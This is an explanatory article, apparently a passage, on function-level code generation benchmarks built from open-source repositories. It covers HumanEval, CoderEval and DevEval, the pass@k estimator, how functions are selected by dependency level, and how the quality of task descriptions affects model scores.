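# Function-Level Code Generation Benchmarks Built from Existing Repositories: Prompts, Tests and Reference Solutions

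## What a function-level benchmark contains and how it is scored

A function-level code generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks that measure how well a language model writes individual functions. A function is a named block of code that takes inputs and usually returns a result. For each task, the model writes a function from a description, and a program runs the code against tests with known answers. The score is roughly the share of tasks on which the code passes.

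Some function-level benchmarks take their tasks from existing repositories, the directories in which developers keep a project's source code, tests and configuration. The benchmark's builders remove one function (the target function), ask a model to write it, put the model's version where the original was and run tests on it. The original human-written code serves as the reference solution. CoderEval contains 230 Python and 230 Java tasks made this way from open-source projects. HumanEval, an older and much better-known benchmark, uses tasks that its builders invented.

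### One task from prompt to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval. HumanEval's first problem is to write `has_close_elements`, a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise.

The model receives a signature and a docstring. The signature, `def has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool:`, gives the function's name, its two parameters and their types, and the return type. The docstring, the text at the top of a Python function that describes it, states the task in one sentence and gives two worked examples. Evaluators often add their own instructions. For example, the *HumanEval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, includes a template with instructions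 to implement the function fully and return only its code.

The model does not see three other parts. The reference solution is a pair of nested loops that compares every number with every other. The tests are assertions that each pair fixed inputs with the result a correct function must return. The environment is the Python version, the installed packages and the limits on what the code may do. EvalScope limits each problem to four seconds by default and recommends a sandbox, an isolated space in which faulty or malicious code cannot damage the host machine.

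Suppose a model completes the function like this (docstring omitted):

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    return any(abs(a - b) < threshold
               for a, b in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]))
```

The test harness is the software that assembles a program, runs the tests and records the outcome. In OpenAI's harness (Hugging Face hosts a copy), the program consists of the prompt, the model's completion, the test code and a last line that runs the tests on the named function. The harness runs this program and records whether it passed, failed or timed out.

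This code fails because it compares each number only with the next one in the list. That happens to be enough for both examples in the docstring, but one of the hidden tests uses the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 with a threshold of 0.1. The right answer is True because the two 2s are identical, but the code returns False because they are not next to each other. It earns no credit for the other tests it would have passed.

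Adding the line `numbers = sorted(numbers)` fixes the function, because the closest pair in a sorted list is always adjacent. The fixed version passes the tests, although its code is very different from the nested loops in the reference solution.

A solution can also fail for reasons other than its logic. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that several models wrote functionally correct HumanEval solutions containing stray Unicode characters, which Python rejected as syntax errors. To avoid these false failures, the evaluators stripped out the characters before running the tests.

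### Why tests replaced text similarity

When Chen and colleagues were writing in 2021, most researchers still scored generated code by how closely it resembled a reference solution. They usually used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short sequences of words the output shares with the reference. In `has_close_elements`, the broken and repaired versions differ by only one line, so a text comparison gives them nearly the same score, and both lose points for not using nested loops.

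Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) give a starker example in *Out of the BLEU*, in which a model was asked to join the strings a, b and c into one. Its answer, `set(['a','b','b'])`, doesn't join the strings and has the wrong letters, but it still scored 48 out of 100. On a dataset of Python one-liners, they found that when two models' scores differed by less than five points, none of six similarity measures reliably matched human judgement about which model was better. Chen and colleagues also found that BLEU scores for correct and incorrect HumanEval solutions overlapped heavily. According to *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), a critical review, CodeBLEU and RUBY, which were designed for code and take a program's structure into account, performed no better than the generic measures.

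The same review traces the switch to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues on turning pseudocode into programs, which counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests. Most evaluations since then have done the same. Chen and colleagues' main argument for this standard was that working programmers already use tests to judge code.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov did not think tests would entirely replace similarity measures, for three reasons. Tests take effort to write for every new language and domain, weak models may pass too few of them for the scores to distinguish one model from another, and nearly correct code gets the same zero as nonsense, even if a developer could fix it in seconds. The first problem is smaller for benchmarks built from repositories, since many projects already have tests. The second has mostly faded as models have improved. The third remains, and it is one reason some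 researchers report both kinds of score. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses tests as its primary measure of correctness and adds CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, only to describe how close the output is to the original.

### Pass@k

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct function on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k solutions per problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen and colleagues pointed out that this estimate can vary a great deal from run to run. They instead generate a larger number of solutions, n, count the c solutions that pass, and compute for each problem:

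pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all possible groups of k solutions, and the numerator counts the groups in which every solution fails. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group of k contains no correct solution. The benchmark's score is the average of pass@k over all its problems.

If three of a problem's ten solutions are correct, the pass@k estimate for k = 1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8 and above, the estimate is exactly 1 because there are only seven failures, so every group includes a correct solution. If a second problem had no correct solutions, pass@5 averaged over the two problems would be about 0.46.

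The formula from Chen and colleagues is unbiased. If p is the model's true chance of success on one attempt, any k of the n solutions amount to k independent attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula averages over every such group, so its expected value is exactly (1 − p)^k. A simpler calculation uses the success rate of 0.30 directly, and 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5 gives only 0.83. This is equivalent to drawing from the ten solutions with replacement, so the same failure can appear twice in a group. Chen and colleagues showed that this method gives too low a figure on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

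The argument depends on n being the number of independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against setting n to the number of test cases run on a single submission. A solution that passes three of ten tests counts as one failed attempt, not as ten attempts with three successes (n = 10, c = 3).

Benchmark builders choose n partly based on cost. Chen and colleagues used 200 solutions per problem. In *CoderEval*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 10, which they considered more realistic given the expense and waiting time in practical use. A high pass@5 helps in practice only if someone can pick the working solution out of the five, and a programmer without tests has no sure way to do that.

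### Where HumanEval came from

Chen and colleagues built HumanEval to evaluate Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code from GitHub. HumanEval has 164 Python problems, each with a signature, a docstring, a reference solution and unit tests (tests of one small piece of code in isolation). There are 7.7 tests per problem on average. Some problems resemble simple programming interview questions.

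OpenAI's engineers and researchers wrote the HumanEval problems by hand instead of taking them from real software projects. They did this because Codex had been trained on a large fraction of GitHub, where solutions to existing problem sets were easy to find. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone. Writing new problems lowered the risk of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. This protection was temporary because, as OpenAI noted in its description of the dataset, HumanEval was itself published on GitHub and would probably end up in later training data.

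In 2021, Chen and colleagues turned functions from real projects into problems with tests, but used them for training. They ran the integration tests of open-source Python projects, which exercise many parts of a program together, and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function call to make unit tests. This produced about 40,000 problems, far fewer than the millions of functions available, because many functions do not take inputs and return outputs, and because most of the objects passed between functions could not be saved and reloaded outside the project. To remove vague or impossible problems, the team had Codex attempt each one 100 times and dropped those it never solved. Together with 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-preparation sites, these became extra training material for a second model, Codex-S.

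Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *Vibe Coding* that frontier models score 95% or higher, and that faults in the dataset account for most of the remaining errors. HumanEval can no longer rank the best models, but *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review of 114 studies, found that function-level benchmarks, including HumanEval, were still the most widely used kind.

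### Standalone and non-standalone functions

The prompt for `has_close_elements` contains everything needed to write it, but much of the code in real projects depends on other code in the project. *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `namespace`, a method from the Python mail package imapclient. It calls `_command_and_check`, another method of its class, and relies on project code such as `parse_response` and `decode_utf7`. A model that has never seen the project has no good way to guess that these exist, however well the prompt describes the task.

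Yu and colleagues call a function standalone if it uses only the language's built-ins and standard library, and non-standalone if it needs anything more. They divide the two groups into six levels according to each function's most distant dependency.

| Level in CoderEval | Most distant thing the function needs | Group |
|---|---|---|
| self-contained | built-ins, such as `print()` | standalone |
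| slib-runnable | the standard library | standalone |
| plib-runnable | public third-party packages | non-standalone |
| class-runnable | other code in its class | non-standalone |
| file-runnable | other code in its file | non-standalone |
| project-runnable | other files in the project | non-standalone |

All of HumanEval falls in the first two rows. To find out how typical that is, Yu and colleagues analysed the 100 most popular Python and 100 most popular Java projects on GitHub. Their software listed every name that a function used but did not define, then checked those names against catalogues of built-ins, standard libraries and public packages. More than 70% of the functions were non-standalone. They note that this figure may be slightly off because they could not guarantee that their catalogue of packages was complete.

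Li and colleagues found a similar non-standalone share, 73%, among a million functions in 500 Python projects. However, they count a function that uses public packages as standalone, so under CoderEval's stricter definition their share would be the same or higher. The share also varies with project size. In *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark of 61 repositories, about 45% of functions and methods had no dependencies on other code, but in repositories of 2,000 lines or more only 26% had none. The 70% figure is probably about right for large, popular projects and too high for small ones.

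Dependencies affect both the prompt and the scoring. Whoever sets up the task has to decide whether to show the model repository context, meaning code from the same project outside the target function. The harness also can't score the function by joining a few pieces of text and running them, so CoderEval's platform keeps a working copy of each project and swaps the generated function into it. For this reason, some authors classify such benchmarks differently. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists CoderEval among repository-level tasks, although the model still writes one function at a time.

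### The choices a builder faces

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, reviewed 672 code benchmarks and wrote a 55-point checklist for building them, from design to public release. Someone building a benchmark from existing repositories first chooses the projects and functions, and decides whether the mix of standalone and non-standalone functions should match real code. The builder then decides whether to keep the original docstring or commission a new description, and what else to put in the prompt, such as imports, examples and surrounding code. The project's own tests may be good enough, or the builder may need to add more. The environment needs the right versions of the language and its packages, and the builder needs to validate the harness by running it on code whose correct verdict is already known, such as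 the reference solution. Finally, the builder decides how many solutions to generate, which values of k to report, and which prompts and logs to publish so that other people can repeat the measurement.

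## Selecting functions from existing repositories

Most functions in a large project would make poor benchmark tasks. Many are only a line or two long, many have no description, and some belong to projects that outsiders cannot run. Yu and colleagues selected CoderEval's 460 tasks from GitHub in four steps. They chose popular projects, filtered the functions automatically, had engineers screen the remaining functions by hand, and then favoured the projects that supplied the most functions.

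### CoderEval's four steps

Developers on GitHub tag their projects by subject or technology. Yu and colleagues took the 14 most frequent tags and, for each tag, the five projects with the most stars. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so stars roughly measure popularity. Three of the tags, gson, jdbc and log4j, name Java technologies. Others concern web services and application design (websocket, microservices, crud and mvc), data formats (json and serialization) or logging, and the remaining four are chat, music, datastructures and leetcode. None covers machine learning, scientific computing or security. Developers are also unlikely to use the tag gson more often than python, so the team probably narrowed the list in a way it did not describe.

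The team then extracted every function from these projects and removed tests, interfaces (declarations with no working code) and deprecated functions, which developers keep only so that older programs don't break. Each remaining function also had to have an English comment, run on CoderEval's platform and pass the project's original tests. A project that doesn't build loses all its functions, because none of them can run.

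Engineers screened what remained using five rules:

- The function contains fewer than ten contextual tokens, which are names that refer to code outside the function, in a package or elsewhere in the project. This removes heavily connected code, such as a start-up routine that calls a dozen other parts of a program.
- At least one of 13 experienced engineers judged that developers often use functions like it. This removes specialised or one-off code that none of the 13 recognised.
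- Its docstring reflects what the code does. This removes functions whose comment is out of date or covers only a side issue, such as a warning to callers.
- It has more than three lines of code. This removes trivial functions, such as one that only returns a stored value.
- It is not a test or a deprecated function. This repeats part of the automatic filter and should remove very little.

The limit on contextual tokens has the most direct effect on what a score means. The imapclient method `namespace`, described earlier, uses six such tokens and would fall within the limit. Yu and colleagues set the limit because they thought a benchmark should leave out functions that are too difficult for every model. That ties the selection to the models of the time, the strongest of which, among those they tested, was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Functions that were too difficult for it might be the most useful ones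 for comparing models now.

The rule about frequent use is the most subjective. A vote from one of the 13 engineers was enough to meet it, because developers differ in which functions they use often. This makes the rule fairly permissive, but it still depends on who the engineers were and what kind of software they had worked on.

In the last step, the team favoured projects that contained many selected functions, so that it had fewer projects to set up and maintain. This produced 230 Java functions from only 10 projects. The team matched that number in Python, drawing on 43 projects. An average Java project therefore supplies 23 tasks, or a tenth of the Java score, while an average Python project supplies about five. If one of the ten Java projects is well represented in a model's training data, the model's Java score could rise noticeably for that reason alone.

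### The six dependency levels

The table gives examples of CoderEval's six dependency levels, with Python counts from a later subset of 221 tasks.

| Level | Example in Python | Example in Java | Python tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| self-contained | `min()` | `System` | 33 |
| slib-runnable | the standard module `subprocess` | `Arrays.sort()` | 25 |
| plib-runnable | the public package `requests` | Google's `gson` library | 19 |
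| class-runnable | an attribute or method reached through `self` | `this.f()` | 54 |
| file-runnable | a constant, such as `URL`, set elsewhere in the file | a function elsewhere in the file | 67 |
| project-runnable | a parent class in another file | a utility class in another file | 23 |

A function may also use anything from the levels above its own in the table. Take this short method:

```python
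def fetch(self, path):
    return requests.get(self.base_url + path).json()
```

The method uses the public package `requests`, but it is class-runnable because it also uses `self.base_url`, which belongs to its class. If the address were a constant at the top of the file, the method would be file-runnable. If the method imported the address from the project's settings file, it would be project-runnable. All three versions are about equally hard to write for someone who can see the whole project. A model given only the description has to guess the name `base_url`, and the level doesn't measure how easy a name is to guess.

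Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) made the subset for *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* by rerunning CoderEval's Python reference solutions and dropping nine that failed their tests. Their counts are safer to use than the percentages in the text of the CoderEval paper, where Yu and colleagues put 84% of the Python tasks at the file level, 54% at the class level and 17% at the standard-library level. These add up to 155%, although each function has only one level. The percentages may count a function once for every kind of dependency it has, but the paper does not say so.

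The results table in the same paper supports the later counts. With ten solutions per task, pass@10 is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once, so each figure must be a whole number divided by the number of tasks at that level. Working backwards gives 35, 28, 21, 55, 68 and 23 tasks, which add up to 230. The same arithmetic for Java gives 80 standalone functions, 100 class-runnable ones, 44 project-runnable ones, and only six for the public-package and file levels combined. The file level is understandably small, since a Java file usually holds a single class. CoderEval's Java results for those two levels, which are 0% for every model, therefore come from only these six functions.

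In the Python subset, 58 of the 221 functions (26%) are standalone and 163 (74%) are non-standalone. Yu and colleagues found a similar share of non-standalone functions, over 70%, in popular projects.

### Length and complexity

CoderEval's Python functions average 32.0 lines, compared with 7.8 for HumanEval's reference solutions. Yu and colleagues also compare the two on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code. For a single function, it is usually the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. HumanEval's reference solution for `has_close_elements` has two loops and two `if` statements, so its complexity is 5.

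The benchmarks are much closer in complexity, at 4.71 for CoderEval's Python functions and 3.62 for HumanEval's. The CoderEval functions are about four times as long but only 30% more complex. Much of the extra length is probably code without branches, such as preparing data and passing it to other functions. The Java functions in CoderEval average 10.2 lines and a complexity of 3.10, so they branch less than HumanEval's.

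Khojah and colleagues found that functions in the 221-task subset range from 3 to 564 lines, with a mean of 32.14 and a standard deviation of 55.82. A spread that wide means a few very long functions pull up the average, and most are probably much shorter than 32 lines. Line counts also depend on what people count. *RealBench* lists HumanEval's solutions at 11.5 lines on average instead of 7.8, which would make CoderEval's functions a little under three times as long.

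Neither measure is a good guide to how difficult a function is for a model. Yu and colleagues describe HumanEval's problems as more algorithmic, whereas CoderEval's standalone functions tend to do simple, practical jobs such as converting an integer to a string. A five-line function can also be hard if it depends on a class the model has never seen. Benchmark builders can still select for longer code with more branches. The Python functions in *ComplexCodeEval* (2024), another function-level benchmark, average 38.21 lines and a complexity of 7.57.

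### What the filters leave out

CoderEval's rules favour documented functions that run outside the original developers' machines and have a limited number of connections to other code. Other datasets give some idea of how much code such rules exclude.

A docstring requirement alone can remove about half of the candidate functions. In a scan of NASA's public repositories, *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) found docstrings on 51.5% of 824,000 Python functions, 41.4% of 224,000 Java functions, and 40.3% of functions across seven languages. NASA's code may not be typical, and popular open-source projects could be better documented. Developers are more likely to document functions that other people will call than small internal helpers, so the documented functions are unlikely to be a random sample.

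Requiring working tests rules out most candidate functions. To build DevEval, Li and colleagues started with 500 Python projects that had unit tests. After removing empty and initialisation functions, they had 590,365 left, but they could run tests for only 3,764 of these, fewer than one in 150. Some functions were excluded because their project failed to install automatically and others because no test called them. The published totals don't separate the two causes.

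*RepoST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner measurement of the effect of building whole projects. Its method copies one function and the project code it calls into a separate script, and replaces outside services with simple stand-ins. Only the packages that function uses have to be installed. From 1,000 randomly chosen Python repositories, the method produced 7,415 working tasks from 824 repositories. Xie and colleagues also applied R2E, an earlier automated method that builds the entire repository, to the same set, and it produced 744 tasks from 123 repositories.

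Whether a function counts as runnable depends heavily on how the benchmark builder tries to run it. About 28% of the functions that Xie and colleagues isolated had no dependencies on other project code, close to the 27% that Li and colleagues found in real projects. Xie and colleagues still excluded functions that use graphics processors or cloud services, and the language model they used to assemble the scripts sometimes altered the function. For their evaluation set, they kept only functions whose code structure had stayed the same.

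Better automation will probably weaken this filter but had not removed it by April 2026. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reads a project's files, installs its dependencies and responds to error messages. On Python repositories, the agent's success rate, measured as the share of usable tests that passed in the finished environment, was 63.2%.

The limit on contextual tokens has left its own mark on CoderEval. Li and colleagues compared CoderEval's Python functions with those in their 500 projects:

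| | CoderEval | 500 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone functions (public packages allowed) | 36% | 27% |
| Project dependencies per non-standalone function | 1.73 | 3.22 |
| Share of dependencies in another file | 19% | 30% |
| Files per project | 71 | 238 |
| Lines per project | 14,572 | 46,313 |

CoderEval therefore has roughly the right share of non-standalone functions, but they depend on about half as many pieces of project code as usual, and those pieces are more often in the same file. The ten-token limit must explain some of this difference, and the smaller projects may explain some of the rest. A CoderEval score is best read as a result for functions from popular projects that are documented, testable and moderately dependent on other project code. It probably overstates how well a model would do on functions with many dependencies across a large codebase.

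### Other ways to choose

After filtering, Li and colleagues chose DevEval's final 1,874 functions so that the shares of standalone and non-standalone functions matched those in the 500 projects. DevEval's non-standalone functions average 3.41 dependencies, close to the average of 3.22 in real projects. This matching cannot restore functions excluded for lacking tests, but it does keep the filters from biasing the benchmark towards standalone code.

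*YABLoCo* (Valeev, Garaev and colleagues, 2025) modelled some of its choices on CoderEval but used much larger projects. Its 215 C and C++ functions come from four repositories: the compiler toolkit llvm, the physics engine bullet3, the security library openssl and the database redis. Redis is the smallest, with about 200,000 lines of C and C++, while llvm has around eight million. Valeev and colleagues rejected the Linux kernel as too complex.

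Valeev and colleagues accepted only functions with 2 to 15 lines, a comment, and at least one test that reached them. They removed near-duplicates and sorted the rest into five levels similar to CoderEval's, from functions with no dependencies to functions that depend on code elsewhere in the project. From each level in each repository they took up to 12 functions, preferring recently changed and heavily tested ones. Three programmers then judged whether each comment was good enough to write the function from, and the team dropped functions that at least two of the programmers had rejected. One rejected comment described a hash table's size as a power of two but didn't explain what to implement.

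Taking equal numbers from each level makes the levels easy to compare, but the overall score no longer reflects how common each kind of function is. It also means that llvm, with 175,001 functions, and redis, with 7,905, each contribute 60 tasks. The choice of repositories strongly affects the score. With ten attempts per task and no repository context, GPT-4 solved 72.7% of the bullet3 tasks but only 19.4% of the llvm tasks. Part of the gap may come from the mix of levels, because bullet3 contributed only two functions with project-level dependencies, compared with 12 from llvm.

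RealBench has people write documentation and tests, so the repositories it uses don't need to have either already. It selects Python repositories published after December 2024, each with more than 10 stars, from the 20 most popular topics on PyPI, Python's main package registry. It groups them by size, from under 500 lines to over 2,000, and discards projects that could not be run. Unlike CoderEval, it asks the model to write an entire repository from a description and design diagrams. The screening problem is still much the same, and the resulting projects are small, averaging about 1,200 lines.

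Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PolyCodeEval*, also did not require docstrings. They drew their function-level tasks from 58 repositories and included every function that has a body of at least three lines and does more than read or set a value, 2,324 in all. A language model wrote the descriptions from the original code, so an undocumented helper had the same chance of inclusion as a well-documented public function. They also did not judge which functions were common or restrict the functions' dependencies. The repositories had to build and pass their own tests, among other conditions, which only 40 of more than 100 candidates collected from GitHub met. The 58 repositories average 2,464 lines, about a twentieth of the average in Li and colleagues' 500 projects.

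## Turning a docstring into a task description

After choosing a function, a benchmark builder has to tell the model what the function should do. The easiest way is to reuse the existing docstring. But developers write docstrings for people who can read the code underneath, so even a good docstring can leave out most of what someone would need to write the function.

### What docstrings leave out

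Even in CoderEval's screened tasks, Yu and colleagues found that some original docstrings explained the function's internal logic, some described how to use it, and some warned about its effects. A warning that a function is slow on large files, for example, helps a programmer decide whether to call it but doesn't help a model write it.

A docstring that does describe behaviour can still fit more than one function:

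```python
def clean_tags(tags):
    """Remove duplicate tags."""
    return list(dict.fromkeys(tags))
```

This function keeps the tags in their original order. A model that sees only the first two lines might finish the function with `return sorted(set(tags))`, which puts the tags in alphabetical order. Both versions remove duplicates, but given the tags b, a, b, the project's version returns b, a and the model's returns a, b. If the project's tests expect the original order, the model's version is a false fail, meaning that the tests reject a solution that is correct according to the docstring. Anyone working on the project would know which order is intended, because they can read the line below the docstring.

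*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) describes a case from html2text, a Python program that converts web pages to formatted text. The whole docstring of its method `soft_br` is "Soft breaks". The method calls another method, `pbr`, and sets an attribute named `br_toggle`, which other parts of the program use to format line breaks. The researchers gave a language model the docstring and the rest of the file. The method it wrote is also consistent with the docstring, but it puts a new line straight into the output and never uses `br_toggle`.

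Many functions have no description. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) is a benchmark built from 20 popular repositories created after January 2025, in which models rebuild a whole file from the rest of the project. The paper reports that 54.4% of functions had no docstring, 27.5% had a single line such as "Create a system message", 7.2% had docstrings that also covered the arguments and return value, and 10.9% had detailed ones with material such as examples and exceptions. Elsewhere, it presents nearly the same figures as shares of its 366 target files, so it is unclear what exactly the team counted. Most of these repositories are recent AI tools, but the documented share of about 46% is close to the 47% that Eghbali and colleagues found in a sample of Python functions, and to the 51.5% in NASA's Python code.

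Only about 18% of the functions in ReCUBE had docstrings that covered both inputs and outputs. Requiring such docstrings would exclude about four in five functions, in addition to those removed by other filters. Benchmark builders can instead accept thin descriptions or write better ones.

### Testing whether a docstring is enough

Eghbali and colleagues propose checking a docstring by experiment. They call a docstring equivalent to a piece of code if a language model can use it, together with the surrounding code, to write a function that behaves the same way. Equivalence therefore depends on the model and the code it can see, so a docstring that is sufficient alongside the whole file may be useless on its own.

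In one experiment, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, read 238 functions from 12 Python projects and wrote a docstring for each in one step. It then rewrote each function from its docstring, with the rest of the file in view but the original body hidden. The new code gave the same test results as the original for 34.0% of the functions. This suggests that a docstring usually leaves something out even when its author has just read the code, although some of the failures must come from the small model's coding mistakes rather than its docstrings.

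Revising the docstrings raised the share to 53.4%. In the team's method, called Documentary, the model compares the regenerated code with the original, lists the differences and changes the docstring to cover them, by default for up to five rounds. The model itself decided when a docstring was good enough, but only 66.4% of the docstrings it approved led to code that matched the original in the tests. A builder who uses this method therefore still needs to run the tests.

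The researchers capped docstrings at half, one, two and three times the length of the function, and a cap equal to the function's length gave the best results. They suspect that longer docstrings contain unnecessary detail that confuses the model. Success also fell as functions got longer. The median function in this sample had nine lines, while CoderEval's Python functions average 32, so sufficient docstrings are probably harder to write for CoderEval.

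A second experiment measured how much the developers' docstrings leave out. The model saw a function's signature, its docstring and a test with the expected values missing, and had to fill them in. The researchers kept only tests on which the model got every value right when it could read the code, so a complete description should have allowed a score near 100%. The model got 58.3% of 480 values right with the original docstrings, 70.2% with docstrings it had written in one step, and 74.2% with Documentary's. Some of the functions probably had no original docstring, which would lower the 58.3% figure.

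One of the missed values differed from the prediction only in type. A constructor reads permitted web addresses from a setting and stores an empty tuple if the setting is absent. The model predicted an empty list from the original docstring. Both are ordinary Python sequences, and few developers would document the choice, but a test that compares the two will fail.

Such detail matters less to people who can see the code. In a small study by the same team, 11 programmers read and then modified functions with either the original docstring or one from Documentary. They rated Documentary's docstrings more helpful for understanding the code, at 3.76 out of 5 against 2.58, but took an average of 6.48 minutes with either kind.

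### Keep it, reword it or write a full requirement

The main argument for keeping the original docstring is realism, since a developer wrote it to describe the function. Keeping it also takes no extra work and avoids adding the benchmark builder's interpretation to the task. The drawbacks are the gaps described above and contamination, because a model trained on public code has probably seen the docstring directly above the answer.

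Yu and colleagues kept the original docstrings and had 13 engineers, each with at least three years' experience in Python or Java, write a second description for every task. They wanted wording that was not in models' training data, descriptions of consistent quality, and a way to measure how much the wording matters. Rewording only partly protects against contamination. The function's name and signature stay the same and the reference solution is still on GitHub, so a model that has memorised the code may still recognise it.

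For DevEval, Li and colleagues considered the original comments too vague to serve as requirements, so they had 13 developers write new ones by hand. The new requirements had to read like something a working developer would write and explain the function's purpose, inputs and outputs. One developer drafted each requirement and another checked it. This took about 674 person-hours, or roughly 14 minutes for each of the 2,846 functions the team kept at this stage.

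DevEval's requirements average 91.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 41.5 for CoderEval's descriptions and 58.8 for HumanEval's. Given only the requirement and the signature, GPT-4 still solved just 17.4% of DevEval's tasks on the first attempt. Most of the tasks depend on other project code, which neither the requirement nor the signature shows. Li and colleagues report no scores for the original comments, so their experiments don't show how much the extra writing helped.

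Language models can do this work much more cheaply. PolyCodeEval used one, and R2E refines existing docstrings automatically. Documentary took 34 seconds and cost less than one US cent per function on average, but it produced a sufficient docstring only about half the time.

A more complete description also changes what the task measures. Documentary's docstring for the constructor above describes how the function splits the setting at the commas, strips the spaces from each part and converts the result into a tuple. This is close to the code in English, and it leaves the model few decisions to make. Li and colleagues' rule that requirements should sound natural discourages such detailed descriptions, but it also makes some gaps likely, since developers don't naturally specify every detail that a test might check. The best compromise is probably to specify whatever the tests check and leave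 the method to the model.

### CoderEval's comparison of original and rewritten docstrings

CoderEval has two descriptions of every task, so Yu and colleagues could give the same models both versions. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two far smaller models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder, each with roughly 300 million parameters. The prompts contained the docstring and the signature, but no other code from the project.

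| Model | Language | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, rewritten | Pass@10, original | Pass@10, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Python | 21.13% | 26.61% | 30.00% | 32.61% |
| CodeGen | Python | 9.48% | 12.26% | 23.48% | 25.65% |
| PanGu-Coder | Python | 11.83% | 13.74% | 27.39% | 24.78% |
| ChatGPT | Java | 35.39% | 26.96% | 46.09% | 37.39% |
| CodeGen | Java | 13.87% | 10.65% | 33.04% | 26.52% |
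| PanGu-Coder | Java | 25.43% | 26.70% | 43.04% | 46.09% |

In Python, the rewritten docstrings raised pass@1 for all three models, with ChatGPT gaining the most at 5.5 points. In Java, ChatGPT lost 8.4 points and CodeGen 3.2, while PanGu-Coder gained 1.3. PanGu-Coder's pass@1 changes could be chance, since scores typically varied by about a point between repeated runs.

The wording also affects which model scores higher. With the original Java docstrings, ChatGPT led PanGu-Coder by ten points at pass@1. With the rewritten docstrings, the two were almost tied at pass@1, and PanGu-Coder led at pass@10, solving 106 of the 230 tasks to ChatGPT's 86. CoderEval's headline results use the original docstrings, so ChatGPT's lead in Java depends partly on that choice.

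Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the engineers changed the Java docstrings more than the Python ones. The researchers measured the overlap between the two versions of each docstring with BLEU and Jaccard similarity, which is the share of distinct words across two texts that appear in both. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Python pairs scored 54.7 on BLEU and 55.2 on Jaccard, while the Java pairs scored 18.1 and 26.9.

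If the amount of rewording explains the results, scores should change more in Java than in Python. ChatGPT's pass@1 changed by 8.4 points in Java and 5.5 in Python, but CodeGen's changed by nearly the same amount in both languages, and PanGu-Coder's changed slightly less in Java. Java scores also started higher. Relative to its starting score, ChatGPT's pass@1 changed by about a quarter in each language, and CodeGen's changed more in Python. The amount of rewording also can't explain why scores rose in one language and fell in the other.

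The second explanation is that models perform better with new wording in a language they were trained specifically for. This fits the Java results, where PanGu-Coder was the only model with a Java-specific version and the only one that improved. It fits the Python results less well, because ChatGPT, a general model, gained the most even though CodeGen and PanGu-Coder both had Python-specific versions. The experiment can't separate the effect of specialisation from other differences between the models, because it tested only three and they differ greatly in size.

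There are at least two other possible explanations. ChatGPT may have partly memorised the Java functions, so that unfamiliar wording removed a useful cue. But then PanGu-Coder's Java version, which was trained on a large body of Java code, might be expected to do worse as well. Or the new Java descriptions may have left out useful details. Java comments often have separate entries for each parameter, the return value and any exceptions, and an engineer who condensed these into a sentence or two could easily have dropped something that the tests check. Reading the tasks that ChatGPT solved with only one of the two descriptions would be a good way to find out.

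### How much the description matters

Two studies seem to disagree about how much a description affects the code a model generates. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) found that deleting every docstring made little difference. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) found that damaging the description could lower a model's score by more than half.

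Rahman and colleagues built RealClassEval, a benchmark of 400 whole Python classes from open-source projects. They gave seven models, including GPT-5, a skeleton of each class with the class and method names, the method signatures and the docstrings, and the models had to fill in the code. In a second version they deleted docstrings at random, leaving about 60% of the text, and in a third they deleted them all.

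Full docstrings raised the average share of tests passed by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points over no docstrings, depending on the model and the age of the classes. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of the 14 comparisons between full and partial docstrings were significant, but those effects were also tiny. In 87% of cases, a model's result for a class was identical with full docstrings and with none.

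Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write three flawed versions of each description in HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems for beginners. The incomplete version omits an essential detail, the ambiguous version has more than one reading, and the contradictory version contains conflicting statements. Five researchers checked that the results were realistic and had the intended flaw. The team corrected any that failed either check and left the tests unchanged.

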